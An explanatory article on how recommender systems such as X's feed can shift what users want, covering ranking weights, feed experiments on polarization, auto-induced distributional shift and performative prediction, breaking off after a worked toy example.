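# Indirect Effects of Recommender Systems That Change What Their Users Want

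## What a recommender is, and what first-, second- and third-order effects are

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, from a pool too large to browse. The items may be songs, films, products, news articles or posts by other people. The idea is older than the web. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that sorted people into types based on their answers to questions about themselves and suggested books for each type. Modern recommenders rarely use such questions and rely instead on records of past behaviour. Collaborative filtering finds people with a similar record and suggests what they chose, while content-based filtering suggests items that resemble the person's earlier choices. Most large services combine the two.

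A recommender can also change its users. Someone who watches the videos an app suggests may come to like different things, and the app then bases its next suggestions on her new habits. Video makers adjust to the changed audience, and other companies adjust to the video makers.

### One request for a feed

The recommender behind the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open to inspection because X published much of its code in 2023 and has updated it several times since. The steps below follow the documentation that X (2026) issued with its May release.

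When a user opens the app, the software fetches her recent history (posts she liked, answered or shared) and the accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts for the feed. Some come from accounts she follows. Others come from a search across the whole platform, in which one neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the software keeps the posts whose numbers are closest to hers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traces a post through the 2025 version of the code, puts the pool at about 1,700 candidates per request. Filters remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, and old posts (the limit in the 2025 code was 48 hours).

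Scoring comes next. For each remaining candidate, a model estimates the probability that she will take each of 15 actions. Most of these are welcome to the platform, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a long pause over the post. Four are complaints: "not interested", block, mute and report. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

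Complaints carry negative weights. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the software sorts the posts by score and takes the top ones. A last filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts.

Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives three weights from the 2023 code, 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example that ignores all other actions, a user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a dog, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying, so it scores 0.100 + 0.020 + 0.135 = 0.255. For a rude remark about parking, the chances are 4%, 1% and 2.5%, so it scores 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.3375, or about 0.368. The remark ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. According to Li and Gao, X published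 weights in August 2026 that cut the reply weight to 5.0. With only that change, the photograph ranks higher, at 0.170 to 0.155.

Both rankings are for the same user and use the same predictions about her. Li and Gao rightly distinguish the probabilities, which are a forecast, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, platforms revise that judgment often. Outsiders have not always been able to see the weights. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all with a default of zero, because X kept the working values out of the release. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that the August 2026 release did include such parameters, though X still withheld the systems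 that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

The user then likes something, scrolls past something else, and answers the parking remark angrily. Her response joins the history that the software will fetch at her next request, and it also becomes training data for later versions of the model. This second path is called the retraining loop, because recommendations shape the behaviour that later versions are trained on. The whole rule that turns a user's history into her next set of items is called the policy. X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature from its policy and that its model learns relevance from sequences of engagement. People at the company still choose weights and filters, but the model estimates what a user wants from what users have done.

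### Engagement and preference

Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares, and most firms train their recommenders to raise it. A preference is how much a person likes or values one thing relative to another at a given time. Preferences can't be recorded directly, so they have to be inferred.

Economists usually infer a person's preferences from her choices. If she picks the dog over the parking remark, she has a "revealed preference" for the dog. If she is asked instead, her answer is a "stated preference". Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that both methods can mislead. People do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can change their answers. People also choose with limited time and knowledge, so their choices may not reflect their preferences. Franklin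 and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot determine both how rational a person is and what she prefers. Suppose a man watches videos until two every morning. He may value the videos more than sleep, or he may value sleep more and be bad at stopping. His viewing record is the same in both cases, so any rule for deciding between them has to come from outside the record.

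Industry has mostly settled on revealed preference. Services used to lean more on ratings, and Franklin and colleagues report that firms widely abandoned them because ratings predicted behaviour less well. (This is a somewhat circular test. If behaviour is the target, past behaviour has a head start over an opinion.)

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds against that person's answers. X was more likely to amplify a post into "For You" if it conflicted with the user's values than if it matched them. The researchers suggest that people engage more with what they disagree with, and that the recommender counts this engagement as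 interest. In 2023, it gave a reply, angry or not, the weight of 27 likes. The questionnaire is itself a stated measure with the weaknesses above, so the finding does not establish that it measures people's values accurately and that clicks do not. But the finding does make it hard to treat engagement as a direct measure of what people value.

### How behaviour creates preferences

Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour produces preferences as well as expressing them. If it only expressed them, a recommender would just measure preferences, perhaps poorly. To explain how behaviour produces preferences, they propose a causal framework with four parts. Preference, which they define more broadly than most economists would, is any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that gives rise to liking or disliking, so it includes habits and emotional reactions. Behaviour is what a person does.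 Capability is the person's physical and psychological skills, including knowledge, attention and willpower. Choice architecture is the environment in which the person acts, including the time available, the options on offer and what other people visibly do.

These parts act on one another as follows:

- Preference and behaviour cause each other.
- Behaviour and capability cause each other: practice builds skill, and people avoid what they find difficult.
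- Behaviour and choice architecture cause each other, because people alter the surroundings they act in.
- Choice architecture also affects capability and preference directly.
- Capability affects preference, because people tend to like what comes easily to them.

Suppose a woman with no interest in music picks up a guitar because her flatmate left it on the sofa. She learns three chords, finds the fourth easier, and after a month looks forward to playing. She came to like the guitar after she started playing, but someone who saw only her practice log for that month might well conclude that she had wanted to play all along.

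In this scheme, a preference affects the other parts only through behaviour, so a preference that is never acted on changes nothing else. A recommender is part of the choice architecture, but unlike a supermarket's shelves, a feed can be rearranged for one person at her next request. Franklin and colleagues warn that this can become a runaway loop, in which the system nudges a person towards certain items and, through her behaviour, gradually changes what she prefers. However, their framework is a preliminary proposal and does not specify how strong any of these links are, so experiments are needed to find out whether the loop runs away or has little effect.

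### The three orders

The literature has no settled usage for "orders of effect", so these are working definitions. A first-order effect is a direct change in a user caused by what the recommender showed her. She may change in what she knows, does or prefers, and a change in her preferences is an induced preference shift. A second-order effect is a response to that change by the retrained model or by the people who deal with the recommender directly, namely creators and the users themselves. A third-order effect is a change outside the platform that follows from second-order effects, for example on other platforms or in newsrooms, politics or law. It may in turn affect the users.

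Marta, an invented user, opens a video app mainly for recipes. In January the app shows her a fifteen-minute home workout between two soup recipes, and she watches it to the end. More workouts follow. She tries a few, discovers that she can do ten press-ups, and by March would rather watch a training video than a cooking one. Some of this might have happened anyway, since people often take up exercise in January. The first-order effect is only the part of this change that the videos caused, so any claim about its size depends on a guess about how Marta's tastes would have developed without them.

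Several second-order effects follow. Marta's viewing record goes into the next round of training, along with those of thousands of people like her. Her record alone would hardly change the model, but thousands can, and the new version predicts more interest in workouts among people who watch soup videos, including some who never showed any. A cook who is losing viewers starts a series on high-protein dinners. Marta follows six trainers and searches for pull-up bars, which changes the candidates for her own feed.

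The change then spreads beyond the app. A rival platform copies the fifteen-minute format, a newspaper starts a column on strength training, and a health ministry drafts rules on advertising protein powders after a boom in them. Marta's mother, who has no account on any of these services, reads the column and buys her daughter a kettlebell. This third-order effect has come back to Marta through events that the app's logs don't record.

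Retraining does not require a real change in taste. If Marta had watched those workouts out of boredom, the model would have received the same data and the cook would have lost the same viewers. The order of an effect does not indicate its size, either. The advertising rules might matter more to more people than Marta's press-ups. A remedy can also correct one effect without changing the others. If the firm capped Marta at two workouts a day, her taste might drift back towards soup while the cook kept filming high-protein dinners and the model kept learning from everyone without a cap.

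"Second-order" also has a meaning in this field that is unrelated to the chain just described. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a second-order preference. For example, Marta may enjoy videos of very lean people and wish that she didn't. That wish involves only Marta and needs no creator, model or newspaper. Franklin and colleagues also describe a third-order preference, the desire that one's preferences should be consistent. Preferences about preferences are also called meta-preferences, a name that avoids confusion with second-order effects. Some proposals use meta-preferences to test whether a change in someone's tastes was acceptable.

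### The parts of the system

A socio-technical system consists of software and the people, firms and rules that affect it and are affected by it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a mobile phone, which looks self-contained but cannot make a call without network companies, standards bodies and regulators. The main parts of a recommender's socio-technical system are these.

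| Part | What it can do to the others |
|---|---|
| Recommender software | Sets which items users meet and which creators find an audience; supplies the firm with engagement figures |
| Users | Provide the training data; reward or desert creators; carry tastes and items to other places |
| Creators and advertisers | Change what is in the pool; tailor items to the ranking rules; leave for another platform |
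| The firm | Chooses weights and filters; sells reach; decides what outsiders may inspect |
| Other platforms and newsrooms | Copy formats; compete for users and creators; put pressure on the firm through reporting |
| Legislators, regulators and courts | Compel disclosure; require design changes; impose fines |

The firm can directly favor some creators over others. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code raised the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy by subscription. It multiplied their scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who did not. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still takes the checkmark as an input. Legislatures can also change what Franklin and colleagues call the choice architecture. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly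 users in the EU to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling users.

### The ripple effect trap

Selbst and colleagues gave an early description of the general problem, though they were writing about fairness in machine learning, not recommenders. They listed five mistakes that designers make when they ignore the social context. One, the "ripple effect trap", is failing to understand how putting a technology into a social system will change that system's existing behaviour and values.

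Selbst and colleagues' main example comes from the criminal courts, where software estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. The score's effects depend on how judges respond to it, as well as on whether it is accurate and fair. A judge may defer to the score because it looks rigorous or resist it because a private company made it, and may treat scores differently after seeing hundreds. The score can also change what judges value. They count at least seven reasons for punishing someone, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score quantifies only one, the need to keep a dangerous person locked up, and judges may come to give the other reasons less weight.

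People also react to being measured, which social scientists call reactivity. COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, drew on a questionnaire that asked, for example, how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants can guess which answers will hurt them, and if enough of them lie, the tool stops working as designed because it depends on honest answers. Creators who study a feed's weights can similarly adjust what they make, but their adjustments change the pool of items and the data for the next model at the same time.

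Selbst and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how large such ripple effects are. They also do not expect a designer to foresee them all. They recommend pilot studies before full deployment, and they ask designers to include at least one technical element and one social element within the system's boundary. For Marta's app, the smallest such boundary would include the ranking model and the cook.

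## How far recommendations change what people want

The story of Marta was based on the assumption that workout videos changed her taste. Experiments can test whether real recommendations do this, and by how much. Every indirect effect that starts with a changed user depends on the answer. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to one of two sets of recommendations and later compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the recommendations. Researchers usually compare a recommender with another recommender or a simple list, and seldom with nothing at all.

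### Displayed ratings

Some services show each user a prediction of how she would rate an item, such as four stars out of five for a film. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review their experiments on whether seeing that prediction affects the rating she gives after watching the film. Ideally it would not, because the prediction is meant to help her choose, and she can judge the film for herself once she has seen it.

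The early evidence comes from *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), which reports three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes. Participants saw a predicted rating that the researchers had raised or lowered, watched the programme and immediately rated it. In this line of experiments, changing the prediction by one star moved participants' own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. Adomavicius and colleagues found the same pattern with films, songs and jokes. The effect appeared whether a real recommender had produced the original prediction or the researchers had made it up.

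Psychologists call the general pattern anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people guessed the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those first asked whether the figure was above or below 10% guessed lower than those first asked about 65%. The usual explanation is that people who are unsure start from the number they were given and adjust it only until it seems plausible. That could explain how people rate a film they saw a year ago. It is less convincing for a joke they heard ten seconds ago, since they can hardly be unsure whether they found it funny.

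Predicted ratings also affected how much people would pay for songs, which suggests that they change more than how people use a five-star scale. In a further set of experiments, participants listened to song samples and named the price they would pay, from 0 to 99 cents. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised that price by almost 20%. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes that recommendations shape preferences as well as reflecting them.

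These experiments are weak evidence of a lasting change in preference, however, because most of them measured people's opinions immediately. Adomavicius and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested whether the bias lasts a day, a week or a month. The effect also seems to require a visible number, since the researchers found no discernible bias when they showed people a list of recommended items without ratings. X's software computes a score for every post but doesn't display it, so anchoring can't explain much of how a feed affects its users unless the like count under a post has the same effect. It might, since other users' average ratings shift people's opinions about as much as personalized predictions do, but Adomavicius and colleagues left other kinds of displayed information to future work.

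### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

A feed influences people mainly through the items it shows them. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this influence during the 2020 US election campaign by comparing users who were given a chronological feed, with the newest post at the top, with users who kept the default algorithm. Academics ran the experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), it ran from October to December and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

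People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time per day than the average US monthly user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than that average, about a fifth less than the first group. Some of the difference went to TikTok and YouTube, which have recommenders of their own. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that people in the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 hours) over the three-month study period, or about five extra minutes a day in total.

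Guess and colleagues also found that the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, it showed them less content that was uncivil and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But after three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or on other political attitudes they measured.

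Two other experiments from the same collaboration had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. This also reduced their exposure to uncivil posts and to sources that repeatedly post misinformation, but it did not make them less polarized. In the other experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. UT Austin reports that participants then knew less about the news, but their polarization did not change.

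### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Switching a real feed to chronological order changes many things at once. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary only the political slant of the recommendations. They built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024 with 8,883 people in total.

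In the first three experiments, participants saw a starting video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. They could skip to the end of a video after 30 seconds. In the "slanted" version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, compared with two in the "balanced" version. The slanted version imitates a filter bubble, a feed that mostly repeats the outlook of what a person has already watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before their session and immediately after it.

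With slanted recommendations, the share of liberal videos people watched was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives than with balanced ones. But someone who picked videos at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted menu offered more videos from one side. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence that people's tastes changed. Training a recommender on those viewing records would still raise its estimate of their interest in one side.

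Liu and colleagues measured attitudes on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the effects of slant were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so the null results are evidence against larger effects. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the largest plausible shift to the right was 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step to the right on each five-point question.

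The questionnaire could detect persuasion. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The slant also had sizeable effects on viewing time in some groups. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in another.

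The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", a sequence of recommendations that becomes steadily more extreme. The researchers assigned participants to fixed playlists on the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed constant, and found no difference in their attitudes afterwards. They also analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube recommended, and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. However, the recommendations they collected did not draw on any individual's viewing history, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system that learns one person's weaknesses over time.

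### Hostile posts on X

A video can argue against a higher minimum wage without expressing dislike of the people who want one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested hostile posts in particular. They measured affective polarization, which means hostility towards the opposing party as opposed to disagreement about policy.

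In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users completed a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that rearranged their "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another, each with its own control group. The first group saw 91% less hostile content than its controls, and the second saw 23% more than its controls.

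The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues equate two degrees with about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States, a comparison that makes the effect sound large partly because the national average changes slowly.

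Short surveys inside the feed also recorded emotions. When hostile content was reduced, anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 on a 100-point scale, and when it was increased, they rose by similar amounts. Neither difference was significant in the survey after the experiment. Nobody repeated the question about the other party a month later, so it is unknown whether the two-degree change faded as the anger did. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a similar immediate reaction. Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers feel worse about their political opponents than tweets in chronological order did, by 0.17 standard deviations (one is roughly how far a typical person is from the average).

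About 74% of Piccardi and colleagues' participants reported no effect of the extension on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also found no significant difference in likes, reposts, replies or time spent. A firm that tracked only engagement would have had little reason to suspect that its users' feelings had changed.

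### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested switching an algorithm off for people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching one on. In 2023, X let its users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. About 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 active US users answered questions about politics. The study could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among former users of the chronological feed, and of switching it off among former users of the algorithmic feed.

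Switching the algorithm on shifted people's opinions in a conservative direction. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index combining all these questions rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Neither party identification nor affective polarization changed.

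Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by an estimated +0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the effects were symmetrical, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. A small sample can't explain the lack of a drop, because the switching-off experiment had about three times as many participants as the switching-on experiment.

One explanation is the accounts that people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. It also showed them posts from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues obtained the follow lists of 2,387 participants and found that people who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. Switching it off did not lead people to unfollow such accounts. The researchers then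 compared what participants would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the seven weeks. The feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Even if they had turned the algorithm off that day, they would have kept seeing posts from many of the accounts it had shown them.

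Following an account is a user's response to what the feed showed her, so it is a second-order effect as defined earlier. Here, following accounts seems to make the first-order effect last after its cause is removed. This may also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect. Its participants had already used the algorithm, and their chronological feed still drew on the friends and pages they had added while using it.

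The asymmetry could also have arisen because the two experiments involved different kinds of people, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. Users of the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the data to match the groups on such characteristics. But they could not match them on unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a group of people and later off again for half of them.

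### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues removed most of one kind of content, which they had picked for its likely effect. Switching to a chronological feed changes several kinds of content at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the switch reduced incivility but increased content from untrustworthy sources. An experiment could therefore find no overall effect from the switch even if some of the posts did have an effect.

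The studies also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues found movement in people's views on a recent criminal investigation but none in their feelings about the two parties, perhaps because those feelings are older and more firmly held. Piccardi and colleagues did move feelings about the other party in a single week, but with a much more targeted change. Most people in Liu and colleagues' experiments had presumably heard arguments about gun control many times.

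Most of what recommenders show people isn't political, and tastes may be easier to change than political attitudes. Someone who has never watched a home workout, for example, has no position to defend. But of the experiments described here, only those on displayed ratings measured taste, and they measured it one song or joke at a time. None followed people for months to see whether they came to prefer one kind of video to another, as Marta did. So the evidence on politics isn't enough to tell whether recommendations changed what she wanted.

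Participants in these experiments had also mostly used recommenders for years, so taking the algorithm away for three months tests whether its effects wear off in that time, and they may not. Experiments in which people leave a platform did find some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized, and one from 2020 in which deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, though by too little to pass the test its researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm, which fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation. But it also removes friends, groups and arguments in the comments, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect was due to the recommender.

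### The case for small effects, and the reply

Sceptics of large effects have considerable evidence. People who saw three videos out of four from one side of the gun debate did not move noticeably towards it. They should have if recommendations could change minds on the scale suggested by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in 2018 that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the century. The short exposure, 23 minutes, is not enough to explain the result. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of experiments in the journal *PNAS* that exposed people to some material and then measured their opinions or decisions. The median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of these experiments found strong effects. The Facebook and Instagram experiment lasted three months and included tens of thousands of people. The effects that researchers do find on political attitudes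 tend to be a few hundredths of a scale or two degrees out of a hundred.

A sceptic can add that people already have political preferences before they see any recommendations. In all versions of the YouTube experiments, the share of videos that liberals and conservatives chose from their own side was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than if they had picked at random. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes from the Meta studies that the algorithm may not be to blame for Americans' polarization.

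These results put an upper limit on the effect of a short exposure, but they don't rule out slow change. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feed moves a viewer by 0.001 per week on Liu and colleagues' index. No experiment described here could detect that in a week. If none of the shift fades, it reaches about 0.1 after two years, several times what their experiments could detect. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total never gets much above 0.01, because at that level the fading cancels the weekly gain. The two totals differ only because of how much of the shift persists, which researchers have hardly measured. The best evidence so far that something can sustain an effect comes from the follow lists on X, and it covers seven weeks on one platform.

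The same uncertainty applies to the two-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found. It might grow each week, level off after the first, or vanish soon after the feed returns to normal. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the change by 52 to estimate a year's effect, or to treat it as the most that a feed can do.

Short experiments also can't capture collective change. Each altered the feeds of a few hundred or a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. Liu and colleagues point out that they held the supply of videos largely fixed, as nearly all research on YouTube does, although creators respond to what people watch. If Marta had been one of a few thousand participants, the cook would have kept filming soup. When a platform changes its ranking for everybody, creators make different videos, which people in any control group would also watch.

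Present evidence suggests that recommendations do not quickly radicalise large numbers of people. The possibility that they change people slowly is mostly untested, but the experiments on X give some reason to take it seriously.

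## What it means for a recommender to be blind to its own influence

A recommender is blind to its own influence when its design predicts users' behaviour without accounting for how the recommender helped cause it. The experiments on X found changes in users' opinions, but X's ranking software does not represent these changes. None of the 15 probabilities in its score concerns how a post will change the user. A system's training data, time horizon, objective or tests can each fail to account for its influence, even when the others do.

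### Four kinds of blindness

Blindness in the data comes from the standard machine learning assumption that every training example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which for a recommender is the mix of users it serves and their responses. The assumption suits a program that forecasts rain, since the forecast has no effect on the clouds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that recommenders commonly rely on it too, even though the items they display can change what users like or drive them off the service. A recommender built on this assumption treats Marta's viewing in March as newer evidence of what she likes, and nothing in the data marks it as partly a result of what the app showed her in January.

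A recommender can also be blind to its later effects if it is myopic, meaning that it optimises only the user's next response. Suppose the app can show Marta a soup video that she has a 60% chance of finishing, or a workout that she has a 50% chance of finishing but that would get her watching workouts for months. A myopic system picks the soup, even if one more soup video would bore her into deleting the app next week. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but firms increasingly optimise engagement over long periods. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the highest total score.

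Planning over a longer horizon does not help a recommender whose objective is blind to changes in users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe standard engagement metrics as "preference-change-agnostic", meaning that the metrics don't count a change in what the user prefers as good or bad. In their model, the value of an item depends on how well it matches the user's preferences at that moment. Suppose that in January Marta has a preference of 0.9 for soup videos and 0.1 for workout videos, so each soup video scores 0.9. If the two figures have swapped by March, each workout video scores 0.9 and the app's score is the same as before. A system could completely change a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

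Changing Marta's preferences could even improve the recommender's score. If she had started at 0.5 for both, pushing her to 0.9 for workouts would have raised the score per video from 0.5 to 0.9. A system that optimises over months therefore has an incentive to change her, in the sense that doing so would raise its score. A myopic system has no such incentive, because the benefit comes later. So an engineer who extends the horizon without changing the objective may make the problem worse.

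Tests that are blind to a recommender's influence can miss all of this. Developers usually hold back part of their logs and check how well a new model predicts it. The clicks in those logs have already happened, so the model cannot change them. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, criticise this method for giving only a snapshot of performance.

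### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's input data that the system itself caused. A recommender causes this kind of shift when it turns soup viewers into workout viewers. The input data of a crash predictor trained on summer data also shifts when the roads freeze, but the weather causes that shift, not the predictor.

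A recommender can cause such a shift in two ways. It can change who the users are, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and lose moderate ones without changing anybody's mind. A recommender can also change what each user likes, which is called concept shift. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a fake news story, which people find more believable if they have seen it before. They presumably also become more interested in similar stories.

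Aggregate figures can hide the difference between these routes. An app might have 500 cooks, who click on 10% of the workouts they see, and 500 athletes, who click on 40%, for an overall click rate of 25%. The firm shows everyone more workouts for a month, and the rate rises to 30%. Half the cooks could have left, so that a workout shown to everyone who remains gets 25 clicks from the 250 cooks and 200 from the athletes, or 225 from 750 people. Or everyone could have stayed, with the cooks now clicking on 20% of workouts, so that a workout gets 300 clicks from 1,000 people. Both give a rate of 30%. The firm could tell these cases apart by following individual users, but it still wouldn't know how many cooks would have left, or taken up exercise, without the extra workouts.

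Such a shift isn't bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data when it works, because the drivers brake and the collisions don't happen. Krueger and colleagues distinguish good shifts from bad ones by whether they serve the designers' goal. That test works well for collisions, which everyone wants to avoid, but less well for a feed, where the firm and its users may have different goals.

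### Performative prediction

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of feedback a general mathematical form, which they called performative prediction. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologise", does something instead of describing something.

The underlying problem is much older than machine learning. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts would invalidate themselves because people would act on them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both range from 0 to 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A plot of outcome against forecast is then an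 unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the forecast.

The 2020 framework deals with a model that makes predictions about many people. Write θ for the model's adjustable settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a firm deploys the model with those settings. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. Write Risk(θ, D) for the model's average loss (a measure of its error) on data from D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

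PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The framework has two notions of a solution:

- A model is a stable point if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model produces.
- A model is an optimal point if no other model has a lower performative risk. Here each model's loss is measured on the data that it would itself produce.

A firm that keeps retraining on its latest data can settle only at a stable point, because only there does retraining return the model that the firm already has. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point when

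ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The number β measures how strongly a change in the data pulls on the model during training. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the model's best setting, and so how strongly it holds the model near that setting. When the condition holds, any change in the model causes a smaller change at the next retraining, so the changes shrink towards zero. After each round, the model's distance from the stable point is at most εβ/γ times what it was before.

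The guarantee requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, and the loss of a large neural network generally doesn't, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a recommender like X's. It still explains why weak feedback tends to settle and strong feedback may not.

### A recommender with no error

Suppose that the number of hours of workouts Marta wants to watch each week is

taste = 1 + 0.5 × prediction

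where the prediction is the number of hours the app expects her to want. The app decides how many workouts to show her on the basis of that number. With a prediction of zero it shows her none, and she wants one hour a week, as she would without the app. Each month the firm retrains the model, which sets the new prediction equal to her latest taste.

| Month | Prediction the app acts on | Marta's taste | Error |
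|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| In the long run | 2 | 2 | 0 |

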